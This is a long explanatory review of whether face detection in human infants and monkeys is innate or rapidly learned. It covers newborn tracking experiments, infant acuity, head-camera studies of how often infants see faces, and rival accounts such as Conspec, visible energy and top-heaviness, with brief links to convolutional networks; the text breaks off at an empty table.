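# Face detection in infancy: innate or rapidly learned, and what the answer suggests for machine learning

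## What it means to call face detection innate or learned

Face detection is the ability to tell that something is a face. Face recognition, the ability to tell one individual's face from another's, is separate and builds on it. Adult humans and monkeys do both quickly, and both species have areas of cortex that respond more to faces than to other things. Since about 1960, psychologists, and later neuroscientists, have disagreed over whether infants are born with face detection or learn it from the faces around them in the first days and months of life.

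In 1975 Goren, Sarty and Wu reported that newborns with a median age of nine minutes followed a moving face-like pattern further than a scrambled one. Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, concluded from this result and their own replication that infants are born with some information about the structure of faces. A later result seemed to conflict with this conclusion. For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised three macaque monkeys without letting them see faces. Brain scans showed few or no normal face patches (face-selective areas in the monkey brain) at an age when other monkeys have them.

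### Orienting, detecting and recognising

Part of the conflict arises because the findings concern different abilities. Orienting, or turning toward a face-like pattern, requires very little of an animal. Morton and Johnson pointed out that an inborn mechanism need only distinguish the parent's face from the other things commonly around, and that two circles side by side might be enough for that.

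Detecting faces as a category is harder, because the animal has to treat many views, sizes and lightings alike while excluding clocks and other round things with marks on them. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, tie detection to the "first-order" arrangement of a face, two eyes above a mouth, and tie telling individuals apart to "second-order" detail, which an animal has to learn. Their definition of detection also includes the rapid drawing of attention, so it covers orienting too. Much of the literature defines detection this way, which causes a good deal of the confusion.

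A newborn that follows three dark blobs may have no category of faces. A monkey without face patches may still have been born with some means of orienting to faces that lies outside the cortex. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024) note in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* that skill with individual faces keeps improving into adulthood, but this is compatible with almost any account of how detection begins.

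### Innate, learned and prior

The behavioural biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings of "innate": present at birth, due to a genetic difference, adapted over evolution, unchanging through development, common to the whole species, and not learned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), he complained that researchers establish one of these properties and then assume another. For example, a psychologist who finds a preference at birth may infer, without further evidence, that experience cannot change it. Scientific training seems to do little to prevent confusion about the term. When Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels gave people descriptions of birdsong in 2013, scientists were as ready as lay people to call a song innate because of a single feature, such as being typical of the species.

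Face detection is innate, in the sense that matters here, if an animal has it without having learned it from experience of faces. An innate ability need not be fixed, adult in form, or present at birth. The changes of puberty, for example, are unlearned but happen years after birth. An ability seen soon after birth may still have been learned, since a baby who has spent its first hour among faces could have learned something from them. For this reason Morton and Johnson argued against very rapid learning, though they admitted that they could not entirely rule it out. They defined "innate" similarly, as arising without specific input from the environment after birth, and added that they did not mean absolute genetic determination.

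*Experience and Brain Development* (Greenough, Black and Wallace, 1987) divides the effects of experience on the brain into two types, according to the kind of information the brain stores. Experience-expectant development relies on experience that every member of a species gets, such as the sight of contrasting edges. The brain produces more synapses (connections between neurons) than it will keep, and activity determines which survive. In monkeys, for example, the fibres carrying input from the two eyes to the visual cortex overlap at first, then gradually retreat into alternating bands about 400 microns wide. If one eye stays shut during this period, its bands end up narrow and those of the open eye wide. Experience-dependent storage is for information that differs between individuals, such as where to find food, and it appears to work by forming new synapses when the event occurs. Learning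 about faces plausibly involves both types. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists seeing faces among the "expected" experiences that typical development sometimes requires, but what a mother looks like differs from child to child.

Much of the argument over faces depends on a separate distinction, between permissive and instructive experience. Experience is permissive if a system needs it to mature but its details do not shape the result, and instructive if it supplies the content. In carnivores such as ferrets, visual experience plays a permissive role in the development of neurons that are selective for direction of movement. These neurons, in the visual cortex, become selective only if the animal has visual experience, but the direction each will prefer is largely settled beforehand. Experience is instructive in cats that see only vertical or only horizontal stripes while growing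 up. Greenough and colleagues recount that neurons in these cats' visual cortex come to respond best to lines close to the orientation the cats saw.

An inborn face detector could need some non-specific stimulation to start working, as Morton and Johnson allowed, and it would then be both innate and dependent on experience. So a deprivation experiment can show that experience is necessary without showing whether it triggers, builds or maintains the detector. Arcaro and colleagues left the last two possibilities open when they wrote that experience is necessary for the "formation, or maintenance" of face areas.

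The corresponding term in machine learning is prior, or inductive bias: anything in a learner, before it sees data, that makes some conclusions easier to reach than others. Bayes' rule makes it explicit:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) · P(h)

How strongly a learner believes a hypothesis after seeing data depends on how well the hypothesis predicts the data and on the learner's prior, which is how strongly it believed the hypothesis beforehand. Most learners, biological or artificial, probably don't store such numbers. But a template for three blobs acts as a prior, and so does an eye that sees only coarse detail, though the template is more specific to faces. It seems most useful to read the positions in this debate as claims about how specific the inborn prior is, since none of the main parties believes that the newborn brain is blank or that experience does nothing.

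### Visual routes in the brain

Signals from the retina travel through the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head. They then pass through a series of further areas, whose neurons respond to larger parts of the visual field and to more complex shapes. These areas are retinotopic, meaning that neighbouring points in the visual field excite neighbouring points on the cortex, so each area holds a map of the field. Arcaro and Livingstone report that such maps extend throughout the visual system of newborn macaques, well before scans can detect any face patches. This inborn arrangement is called the retinotopic proto-map.

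In adult humans, the core face-selective areas lie in the inferior occipital gyrus, the lateral fusiform gyrus and the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove on the side of the brain. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (Simion and Di Giorgio, 2015) describes a model in which the occipital area handles an early stage of processing and feeds the other two. The fusiform area then processes the lasting features of a face, and the superior temporal sulcus processes changeable ones such as expression. Macaques typically have four or five face patches along the superior temporal sulcus.

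A subcortical route also carries signals from the retina to the amygdala, bypassing the visual cortex. It runs through the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to steer the eyes, and the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus. Defenders of an inborn detector often place it somewhere along this route, partly because the cortex is so immature at birth. Neurons in the pulvinar and superior colliculus of monkeys respond very quickly to face-like patterns, but Kobylkov and Vallortigara concede that these neurons respond no differently when the pattern is upside down, so they may not be detecting faces.

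### Three accounts of the newborn's bias

**An inborn face detector.** Morton and Johnson proposed a mechanism, Conspec, that holds information about what members of one's own species look like and needs no exposure to faces. That information may be no more detailed than three high-contrast blobs placed like two eyes and a mouth. A separate mechanism, Conlern, learns what faces look like, and on their account does not influence looking until about two months of age. In *The two-process theory of face processing*, Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2014) describe the relation as tutoring, in which Conspec turns the infant toward faces and the developing cortex learns from what it then receives. The model came from work on chicks, and Giorgio Vallortigara, who also studies chicks, defends an innate detector on similar grounds. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* contains a strong form of the claim,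 that the preference for faces is present from birth or hatching, does not depend on rapid early learning, and may be common to many vertebrates. Critics reply that a detector for a specific number of elements in a specific arrangement would be hard to wire in without experience. Kobylkov and Vallortigara respond that zebrafish larvae have a dedicated neural pathway for responding to small moving prey, though they grant that a face is harder to detect.

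Francesca Simion, Chiara Turati and their colleagues accept that newborns look more at faces, but argue that general visual biases can explain this without a mechanism specifically for faces. Newborns prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half (a top-heavy bias) and patterns whose inner elements fit the outline, with more of them at the wide end. Faces have both properties. Simion and Di Giorgio think these biases probably result from an immature visual system. They also think the biases are enough to ensure that infants often see faces, and that experience then builds the category. By three months the general biases no longer explain the preference, because infants then prefer a face even to a scrambled face with more features at the top. Kobylkov and Vallortigara object that no single bias accounts for all the newborn results, so the theory needs many filters at once. If they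 are right, researchers who favour general biases and those who favour a face-specific mechanism may end up describing much the same mechanism and disagreeing about what it evolved for, which looking times alone will not settle.

Margaret Livingstone and Michael Arcaro argue that what is inborn in the cortex is a retinotopic proto-map. Neurons that serve the centre of gaze cover small patches of the visual field, so they are better suited to short, curved contours than to long, straight ones. Infants look at faces a great deal, so images of faces keep landing on this part of the map, and the resulting activity gradually turns it into a face area. The same process should produce areas for things that evolution could not have prepared the brain to recognise. Young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart did develop areas for those symbols, in consistent places. Livingstone's group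 is willing to accept that subcortical processes start infants looking at faces, but rejects the idea of a face template. Kobylkov and Vallortigara ask why the centre of the map should favour such shapes unless evolution adapted it to important things like faces. The small patches offer a partial answer, since a preference for curves could follow from fine resolution at the centre of gaze, whatever that resolution was originally for.

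### Reading an infant's gaze and brain signals

Infants cannot report what they see, so most of the evidence comes from where they look. The psychologist Robert Fantz introduced preferential looking in 1961. The experimenter shows two pictures, side by side or one after another, and an observer records how long the infant looks at each. If infants as a group look reliably longer at one, they can tell the two apart. Fantz found that newborns look longer at schematic faces, and also at bull's-eyes, than at a blank coloured field. This shows that newborns can see patterns, but not that they respond to faces in particular. In this literature, "preference" refers to looking time and does not imply liking. A lack of preference proves little, because an infant may see the difference and still look at both pictures for equally long.

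Habituation avoids this problem. The experimenter shows one picture repeatedly until the infant looks at it less, then changes the picture. If looking time rises again, the infant has noticed the change. The method suits questions about recognition, and it works on animals. *Individuation and holistic processing of faces in rhesus monkeys* used a version of it to show that monkeys can tell individual macaques apart by their faces, but not individual birds or dogs.

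Whether infants appear to prefer faces can depend on the task. Morton and Johnson describe five-week-old infants who looked about equally long at a schematic face and at three altered versions of it. Other five-week-olds sat in a slowly rotating chair and had to turn their heads to keep the picture in view, and they followed the face longest. At ten weeks the pattern reversed, and infants preferred the face when simply looking but showed no preference for it in the chair. Morton and Johnson took this as evidence for two separate mechanisms. At the least, it means that a claim about whether infants of a given age prefer faces is incomplete unless it specifies the task.

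Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates brain activity to within millimetres by tracking changes in the blood supply, but the subject must keep still. For *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, researchers scanned awake infant monkeys with their heads in a foam-padded helmet, gave them a contrast agent to strengthen the signal, and discarded data from periods when the animals were not looking. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It works on babies a few days old and times a response to the millisecond, but it locates the response only roughly.

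With either method, whether a response counts as "face-selective" depends on what faces are compared with. Arcaro and Livingstone report that infant macaques responded more to films of faces than to films of scenes early on, but selectivity for still pictures of faces appeared only at around 200 days. They suspect that motion and other image statistics produced the early difference. A researcher who accepts the comparison with scenes will therefore date the first face areas months earlier than one who insists on a comparison with objects.

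### Convolutional networks

Nobody can ethically raise a child without faces. Some researchers therefore turn to artificial neural networks, where they control both the starting structure and every image that goes in. The usual choice is a convolutional network. It takes an image as a grid of numbers. Its first layer has a set of small filters, each a grid of weights, perhaps three by three. The network slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products:

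y(i, j) = max(0, b + Σ w(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v))

Here x is the image, w the filter and b a constant. The sum runs over the cells (u, v) of the filter, and the max sets negative results to zero. The output y is a new grid with high values wherever the image matches the filter, for instance along edges of a certain tilt. The next layer applies its own filters to the grids from the first, so later filters cover more of the image and respond to more complicated combinations of features. A final layer turns the result into a score for each category, such as "dog" or "chair".

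The weights start as random numbers. In the standard form of training, the network receives an image with a known label, and the training program computes a loss L, which is large when the correct label gets a low score. The program then works backwards through the layers to find how L would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

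where η sets the size of the step. Over a great many images the filters become useful for sorting the categories. The weights are what the network learns. The layout comes from its designers, and it carries a prior, because the same filter runs over the whole image and so a pattern learned in one corner counts in every other.

Researchers can use neural networks for two kinds of experiment on faces. One is to control the training images. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained AlexNet, a well-known network, after removing every image that contained a face. The other is to skip training, as in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, where random filters stand in for the noisy early wiring between retina and thalamus. Standard networks of this type have no eye movements, no subcortical route and no control over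 their input, so they are better suited to testing how a category of faces could form than to explaining why a newborn turns its head toward a face.

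## What a newborn can see, and how often it sees faces

An inborn face detector, a general visual bias and a learning cortex would all depend on the input from a newborn's eyes. For the first months, that input is a coarse, washed-out view of whatever is straight ahead, which is quite often a face.

### A coarse and narrow view

Researchers use preferential looking to measure an infant's acuity, the finest detail it can see. They show a striped patch beside a plain grey one and narrow the stripes until the infant no longer looks at them more than at the grey. Maurer explains in *Visual Development* that the narrowest stripes newborns respond to are about 40 times wider than the narrowest an adult can see.

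Vision scientists usually give acuity in cycles per degree. A cycle is one dark stripe plus one light stripe, and a degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. An adult with 20/20 sight resolves about 30 cycles per degree, so a newborn with a fortieth of that acuity would resolve 0.75. Scalp recordings from infants one to ten days old gave a similar estimate, about 0.85.

Newborns also need strong contrast. For stripes, contrast is the difference between the highest and lowest luminance divided by their sum:

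C = (Lmax − Lmin) / (Lmax + Lmin)

Contrast ranges from near zero for two similar greys to nearly 100% for black on white. Even for wide stripes, newborns need more than 100 times the contrast that adults do. Their threshold is about 50%, whether measured by recording brain responses or by watching whether they follow a striped card. In *Detection of contrast by the newborn and 2-month-old infant*, however, newborns looked longer at checkerboards than at plain grey when the checks contrasted by 11%, though not when they contrasted by 5%. The different patterns and criteria may explain some of the gap between these results, but the gap is large enough to make any precise picture of what a newborn sees doubtful. Maurer concludes that newborns can see the eyes and hairline of a face but not the nose, and probably the mouth only if teeth or make-up heighten its contrast.

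Newborns see poorly mostly because of the retina. Adults see fine detail with the fovea, a small central region packed with cones, the cells used for daytime vision. A newborn's foveal cones are short, wide and far apart, and other cells still cover them and block some of the light. By one estimate, the newborn's cones transmit light 350 times less efficiently than an adult's. Computer models of the immature retina account for much of the poor acuity and contrast sensitivity, but not all. The rest probably comes from the thalamus and the primary visual cortex, where neurons are less sensitive in infant monkeys than in adult ones. In the human primary visual cortex, the density of synapses keeps rising until about eight months after birth.

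Newborns also have a narrow field of view. They turn toward a large flashing light only if it is within about 30 degrees of the centre of their view, whereas adults can detect one more than 100 degrees out. Babies who are already looking at something respond even less to things at the side. Newborns cannot yet tell which way things are moving, so they probably see a talking mouth as change or flicker. Their two eyes work independently until about three months.

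Colour vision is weak at birth but matures sooner than acuity. Newborns look longer at red-and-white, green-and-white or yellow-and-white checks than at plain white, but they do not distinguish blue-and-white checks from plain white. By four to six months, infants tell hues apart about as well as adults do, according to Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*.

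Acuity improves about eightfold in the first six months, to around 20/100, and on Maurer's account takes another six or seven years to reach adult levels. Jinsi and colleagues cite studies that found near-adult acuity at 6 to 12 months, so the end point is less certain than the early rise. Contrast sensitivity climbs quickly between about 5 and 12 weeks, but at three months it is still about 50 times lower than an adult's. Macaques go through the same sequence faster, reaching adult levels at 9 to 12 months according to *Postnatal Development of Visual Cortical Function in the Mammalian Brain*, so a monkey has much more mature vision than a baby of the same age. Premature babies' acuity tracks their age from conception rather than from birth, so extra time spent seeing doesn't speed up its development.

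### How much of a face gets through

The closer a face is, the more of the visual field it fills, and the more of its detail a blurred eye can pass. A face of width w at distance d spans an angle of

θ = 2 · arctan(w / 2d)

Multiplying this angle by the acuity limit f, in cycles per degree, gives the greatest number of cycles the infant can see across the width of the face. Suppose a newborn has an acuity of 20/600, meaning that it sees at 20 feet what an adult with normal vision sees at 600. Then f = 30 × 20/600 = 1 cycle per degree. For a face 16 cm wide, the results are roughly as follows.

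| Distance | Width of the face | Newborn (20/600) | Six months (20/100) | Adult (20/20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 30 degrees | 30 cycles | 180 cycles | 900 cycles |
| 60 cm | 15 degrees | 15 cycles | 90 cycles | 450 cycles |
| 2 m | 4.6 degrees | 4.6 cycles | 27 cycles | 140 cycles |

Experiments with filtered photographs suggest that adults identify people mainly from detail of about 8 to 16 cycles per face width. On acuity alone, a newborn can see enough detail to tell people apart when held in a caregiver's arms, but not when looking across a room. Detecting a face requires less detail, because two dark eyes with lighter skin between and beside them make only about two cycles across the face. A newborn could therefore see this basic layout even at 2 m. By six months, an infant can see nearly as much detail in a face across the room as a newborn can in a face at 30 cm.

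The newborn figures are upper limits, because researchers measure acuity with stripes of the highest possible contrast. Much of a face has lower contrast, so newborns see less of its fine detail than these figures would suggest. As an illustration, if low contrast halved the usable limit, 15 cycles would remain at 30 cm and a little over 2 at 2 m.

Simulated pictures of a newborn's view rest on the same kind of reasoning. Researchers who describe their simulation on the website Serious Science turned measurements of newborn contrast sensitivity into a filter and applied it to images of faces. They assumed that, for detail of a given fineness, the newborn's visual system weakens strong and faint contrasts by the same proportion. The accuracy of such pictures depends on that assumption and on the sensitivity measurements, which differ by a factor of four or five.

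### Faces in front of the infant

Until small wearable cameras became available, nobody had good figures for how often faces come close enough for a young infant to see. Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015) explain why this frequency matters in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*. By three months, an infant has been awake for about 800 hours. If only 30 of those hours contained faces, the case for inborn propensities would be stronger, whereas 300 hours would leave far more room for learning.

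Researchers fitted cameras to the hats of 22 infants in Indiana, aged 1 to 11 months, and asked parents to record ordinary waking life. From over 100 hours of video, they took one frame every five seconds, about 72,000 frames. They counted a frame as containing a face if at least three of four coders saw a face or part of one. Faces were in view for about 15 minutes of every hour for the youngest infants and 5 minutes for the oldest. Using published norms for sleep, the researchers estimated that infants had faces in view for a total of about 210 hours by three months and about 620 of 3,100 waking hours by eleven months.

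The faces also varied little. An infant's recordings contained eight different people on average, but a few of them accounted for most of the time that faces were in view. In other head-camera research, summarised by Damon, Quinn and Pascalis (2021), the main caregiver accounted for 44% of a three-month-old's exposure to faces and the second caregiver for 17%. At every age, more than half of the faces showed both eyes. The youngest infants saw most faces from within two feet (about 60 cm), a cutoff that Jayaraman and colleagues chose because a newborn should be able to make out the iris at that distance.

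Faces also stay in view longer in the early months. In *Faces in early visual environments are persistent not just frequent* (2018), Jayaraman and Smith enlarged the sample to 51 infants and counted how many successive frames showed the same person's face. At one to three months, 17% of these runs lasted four frames (about 20 seconds) or more, compared with 5 to 10% at older ages. Long runs were more likely than short ones to show a close, frontal, familiar face. In this larger sample, faces were in view for 18 minutes per hour at the youngest ages and 10 minutes per hour after the first birthday, but the shares of faces that were close, frontal or familiar no longer changed reliably with age. The early months therefore seem to differ from later ones more clearly in how often and how long faces appear than in what the faces look like.

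The 2015 team found in *Why Are Faces Denser in the Visual Experiences of Younger Than Older Infants?* (2017) that young babies have people in front of them no more often than older children do, even though they need constant care. Parents of 84 children kept half-hourly logs, which showed someone else in the room at least 95% of the time at every age from 3 to 24 months. Camera images from 36 children contained some part of another person for about 24 minutes per hour, regardless of age. These views of people included a face 65% of the time for infants of two months or less, and 25% of the time for children over 18 months. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* reports that older children instead see other people's hands, usually holding or moving an object.

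These results come mostly from one American town, and the samples overlap heavily. Colwell and Smith (2026) provide a useful check in *Comparing early face experiences across two communities*, which compares infants in a US town with infants in a crowded fishing village in India. The American infants saw more faces, while the Indian infants saw more different people. In both places, faces became rarer and more distant over the first year, most views were frontal, and most of the faces belonged to a few people.

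Nikolov and D'Souza (2026), in *Non-Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years*, used a face-detection program on recordings of 29 British children aged 2 to 30 months at play. The frequency of faces in the middle of the view fell steeply in early infancy, roughly as children learned to sit, then rose slightly after the first year. The typical size of a face in the image did not change with age, which does not fit well with the idea that faces are closest when infants are youngest. However, the sample had few very young infants, and the program missed about a fifth of the faces that human coders found.

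A more serious difficulty is that a head camera records what is in front of the head, whether or not the child looks at it. Kaplan, Martinez and Yu, in *Using Head-Mounted Eye Tracking to Examine Infant Face Looking During Naturalistic Freeplay* (2025), tracked the eyes of children aged 14 to 31 months while they played with a parent. The parent's face was in view 23% of the time, and the children looked at it for only 19% of that. If three-month-olds looked at faces equally rarely, their 210 hours with faces in view would include only about 40 hours of looking at them, close to the 30 that would favour inborn propensities. Young infants probably look at faces more than toddlers do, because a toddler at play has toys to handle and can turn away, while a newborn with a narrow field of view, lying under a face 30 degrees wide, has little else to look at. Settling the number would require eye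 tracking during everyday life in the first weeks.

### Edges, windows and walls

Faces fill about a quarter of a young infant's waking view. *An edge-simplicity bias in the visual input to young infants* (Anderson, Candy and colleagues, 2024) examined the whole view, comparing 25,000 head-camera images from ten infants aged 3 to 13 weeks with 25,000 from ten adults in the same community, mostly recorded at home. For each image, the researchers measured how many edges it contained, how much those edges shared one orientation, its overall contrast, and how much of that contrast lay in coarse detail.

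The infants' images were simpler. A clustering program given these four measurements put 73% of the infants' images in a group with few edges at few orientations, compared with 52% of the adults' images. Anderson and colleagues estimate that an infant is awake for roughly 720 hours before three months of age, and 73% of that time amounts to 528 hours. (Jayaraman and colleagues estimate 800 waking hours from the same sleep norms, so these totals are approximate.) The total was 245 hours under a stricter standard, which counted only images that exceeded the typical infant image on at least three of the four measures.

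These simple, high-contrast scenes were not mostly faces, so they support a learning account less than they might have. Among the infant images that were both simplest and easiest to see, more than 80% contained windows, doors, walls or light fittings. Some of these images may also have contained faces, because the coders had only architectural features to choose from. Still, a preference for simple edges seems as likely to draw an infant's gaze to a window frame as to a face.

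Blur did not explain the simplicity either. Filtering the images to imitate an eight-week-old's eyesight changed the share of simple infant images by less than one percentage point. The same filter made the adult images simpler, but still not as simple as the unfiltered infant images. The selection must therefore happen before light enters the eye, through where adults put the baby and where the baby points its head. This result does not show whether blur helps learning.

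### Who chooses what the infant sees

An infant that knew nothing about faces would still see many of them, close enough for its eyes to make out. It cannot move around, so it sees only from where adults place it, and they lean in to feed, change and talk to it. Its acuity is too poor to see much detail in people further away. At least 60% of the faces recorded from infants under three months were within two feet, though the share ranged from 46 to 92% across infants. Applying the 60% figure to the 210-hour estimate gives about 125 hours of near faces by three months.

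Evolution could have relied on this arrangement. Jayaraman and colleagues cite the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb's argument that natural selection can secure an outcome by constraining the young animal's environment as well as its brain. Babies would then see many faces because they are helpless and their parents are attentive, and they would not need an inborn template. But the team also notes that near, frontal faces are what a template for two eyes above a mouth would pick out, so the environment and such a template "fit together like a glove on a hand". The abundance of faces makes learning more feasible, but it doesn't make an inborn detector less likely.

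The cameras also cannot fully separate the infant's surroundings from its own preferences. If newborns turn their heads toward faces, more faces will appear in the recordings, and the preference will have produced some of the exposure that is supposed to explain it. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that toddlers do something similar, because nearly 40% of the toddlers' looks at a parent's face began within a quarter of a second of the face coming into view. Young infants control their heads slowly and unreliably, so the effect is probably smaller for them, but no one has measured it.

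Seeing faces for 210 hours over three months averages more than two hours a day, so a baby tested on its second or third day might already have seen faces for several hours. The estimate for those first days is an extrapolation, since the youngest infants to wear the cameras were about three weeks old. The babies whom Goren, Sarty and Wu tested at a median age of nine minutes had seen almost nothing.

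## Why newborns turn toward face-like patterns

### Tests in the first hour

In *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants* (1975), Goren, Sarty and Wu moved patterns in front of 40 newborns and measured how far the babies turned their eyes and heads to follow. The babies followed a schematic face further than two scrambled faces or a blank. Since the babies had not seen a real face before the test, Goren and colleagues suggested that people may be born responsive to faces.

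Psychologists largely ignored the finding for more than a decade. Morton and Johnson think this was partly because it was hard to reconcile with gradual learning. Other experiments had found that two-month-olds look longer at a schematic face than at a scrambled one, but one-month-olds do not. Learning could explain why a preference appears at two months, but not why newborns have one and then lose it.

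Maurer and Young partly replicated the result in 1983. The newborns followed the face further with their eyes but not their heads, and only when the alternative was severely scrambled. Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues then ran two stricter replications, published in 1991 as *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*.

In their first experiment, 24 babies with a mean age of 37 minutes lay on the experimenter's lap under a large protractor. The experimenter held a white, head-shaped board about 20 cm from the baby's face and, once the baby looked at it, moved it sideways at roughly 5 degrees per second. She saw only the backs of the boards, so she did not know which pattern the baby saw. On average, the babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank through 21. Adding scrambled features to a blank board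 therefore increased tracking by 19 degrees, and arranging those features as a face increased it by another 8.

The second experiment, at a different hospital, tested 41 babies within about an hour of birth. It compared a detailed schematic face with three dark squares placed like eyes and a mouth, the same squares upside down, and a face with its features in the wrong places. The babies' eyes followed the detailed face further than the upside-down squares or the misplaced features, but their head turns did not differ. Their response to the upright squares did not differ reliably from their response to the detailed face or to the upside-down squares. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the simplest view, which Morton and Johnson took, that three blobs in the right places are enough. Later tests on slightly older newborns support it better.

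In *Newborns' Preference for Faces*, Turati, Simion and colleagues (2002) mention a failed replication by Easterbrook and colleagues (1999) but judge that most of the literature supports the effect. According to *Face Orientation and Motion Differently Affect the Deployment of Visual Attention*, researchers have since found that newborns prefer upright faces, with both still and moving images and with both drawings and real faces.

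Morton and Johnson give several reasons to doubt that the babies had learned about faces before the test. The delivery staff and experimenters in the 1975 study wore partial face masks. If babies were learning quickly, the older ones should have shown a stronger preference, but among the 41 babies in the second replication the correlation between age and preference was slightly negative (−0.20, which could easily be chance). Among 20 babies tested on their second day, it was −0.50. In another experiment, newborns' experience of a solid object did not carry over to a flat picture of it, so a glimpse of the mother might not have helped them with a drawing.

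None of these arguments is decisive. A partial mask probably leaves the eyes visible, and a baby that learned everything it needed in the first few minutes would show no further rise with age. But a baby would have to learn extraordinarily fast from a few minutes of blurred, half-covered faces, so some unlearned bias is the more likely explanation.

### Conspec and Conlern over the first five months

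Morton and Johnson proposed their theory mainly to explain why the preference seems to vanish and come back. They considered three possibilities. A single mechanism might weaken after birth and then recover. Following a moving pattern might be a more sensitive test than looking at a still one. Or there might be two mechanisms, each showing up in a different task.

The rotating-chair experiment helped decide between the explanations, because ten-week-olds preferred the face only when they simply looked at it. If a single mechanism had recovered, or if the test had just been more sensitive, they should have preferred the face in both tasks. The remaining explanation was that there are two mechanisms, which Morton and Johnson argue develop as follows.

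1. From birth, Conspec turns the infant toward anything at the side of its view that fits a rough description of a face. It probably works through the superior colliculus.
2. During the first two months, information about faces also enters the cortex, where Conlern stores it without yet influencing where the infant looks. Conlern need not be specialised for faces, since Conspec keeps supplying them.
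3. In the second month or so, maturing cortical pathways begin to inhibit the subcortical ones, and the newborn's response fades.
4. By about two months, Conlern knows enough about faces to produce a preference when the infant looks straight at a picture.
5. By five months, a still, colourless drawing of a face has become dull. In one of Morton and Johnson's experiments, five-month-olds had no preference for a still schematic face, but did prefer one whose features moved.

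The evidence for when the preference fades comes from small groups. In the chair, 21 infants aged 23 to 30 days followed the face further than two of the three altered versions, while 17 infants aged 34 to 43 days showed no reliable preference. The researchers divided the infants by age only after seeing the overall result, so "between four and six weeks" is a rough estimate. A later review, *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years*, found a similar pattern for still pictures: newborns preferred faces, most studies found no preference between one and three months, and infants consistently preferred faces after three and a half months. The review also notes that a preference is easy to miss in very young infants because their moods are changeable.

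It is less clear that the early mechanism switches off. *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences* describes an alternative in which it keeps working but competes with new biases from the cortex. Defenders of Conspec have moved toward this view. In the updated theory, as Simion and Di Giorgio describe it, Conspec detects coarse, face-like patterns and remains active throughout life. This makes the theory harder to test, because a missing preference at six weeks no longer shows that the mechanism has switched off.

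Morton and Johnson also thought that Conspec works mainly at the edge of vision. Newborns cannot follow a moving object smoothly. Their eyes stay still until it has drifted about 10 degrees away, then jump to it, so a newborn "tracking" a face is repeatedly turning toward it. This could explain why some experiments with still pictures found no preference for faces. However, later experiments in Padua found a clear preference for face-like patterns when the patterns were still and their inner edges were only about 15 degrees from the centre of view, so the preference does not depend on movement or on the far periphery.

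### Visible energy

The main rival in 1991 was the sensory account, on which newborns look at whatever their immature eyes pick up best. It relies on the fact that any picture is a sum of wave-like stripes. Along one dimension, the luminance of a pattern is

I(x) = I₀ + Σ Aₖ · cos(2π fₖ x + φₖ)

where I₀ is the average luminance, fₖ is the spatial frequency of each set of stripes (how fine they are), Aₖ is their amplitude (how strong they are) and φₖ is their phase (where the light and dark bands fall). In simplified form, the attractiveness of a pattern is then

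E = Σ S(fₖ) · Aₖ

where S(f) is the infant's sensitivity to stripes of that fineness. For newborns, S is highest at about 0.2 to 0.5 cycles per degree and close to zero above 2. Phase does not appear in the formula, so only the strength of the stripes matters and not how they line up to form a picture.

The formula works well for checks, stripes and bull's-eyes. Morton and his colleagues found that a checkerboard designed to score highly drew a much stronger response from newborns than their schematic face did. But turning a picture upside down changes only the phases, so the formula gives an upright and an inverted face the same score.

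In 1987 Kathleen Kleiner tested the sensory account on 48 newborns, aged 1.7 days on average. She separated a schematic face and a lattice into their amplitudes and phases, then swapped the phases to make two hybrids. The newborns preferred patterns with the face's amplitudes, as the account predicts. When both patterns had the lattice's amplitudes, the source of the phases made no difference. But when both had the face's amplitudes, the newborns spent 69% of their looking time on the original schematic face. Morton and Johnson took this result as evidence for Conspec. Kleiner instead revised the account, proposing that infants compare visible energy first and use structure only when the energy is equal.

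In 1996, Umilta, Simion and Valenza reported experiments in *Newborn's Preference for Faces* that count against the revision. Newborns about one to six days old saw two white head shapes side by side, each with three square blobs inside. They looked longer at an upright arrangement than at an inverted one. When both arrangements were inverted, 11 newborns looked more than twice as long at striped blobs, which suited their eyesight better, as at plain black ones (54 seconds against 23). The deciding test paired an upright face with plain blobs and an inverted one with striped blobs. If visible energy mattered most, the newborns should have looked longer at the striped blobs, but they looked at the upright face for about 80 seconds and at the inverted one for 49.

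Visible energy affects where newborns look, and the checkerboard shows that it can matter more than whether a pattern resembles a face. But it cannot explain why newborns prefer upright faces to upside-down ones.

### Top-heaviness and the fit with the outline

An upright face also has more features in its top half than an inverted one. Simion had helped run the 1996 experiments and had read them as support for a face mechanism, but she and her colleagues later argued that this simpler property might explain the results. They showed newborns pairs of patterns, each made of five dark squares inside a square frame, arranged for instance as a T or as four squares above one. In all three pairs they tried, the newborns looked longer at the pattern with more squares at the top, although none of the patterns looked much like a face.

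The group also tested congruency, their term for how well the inner elements fit the outline, by showing newborns triangles and trapezoids. The newborns looked longer at shapes with most of the inner elements at the wide end.

A small example shows why these biases are hard to tell from a face detector. Two rules score the dark cells in a 3 by 3 grid of dark and light cells. The template rule adds 1 for each dark cell at the top left, top right or bottom middle, where eyes and a mouth would be, and subtracts 1 for each dark cell anywhere else. The top-heavy rule subtracts the number of dark cells in the bottom row from the number in the top row.

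| Pattern | Dark cells | Template score | Top-heavy score |
|---|---|---|---|
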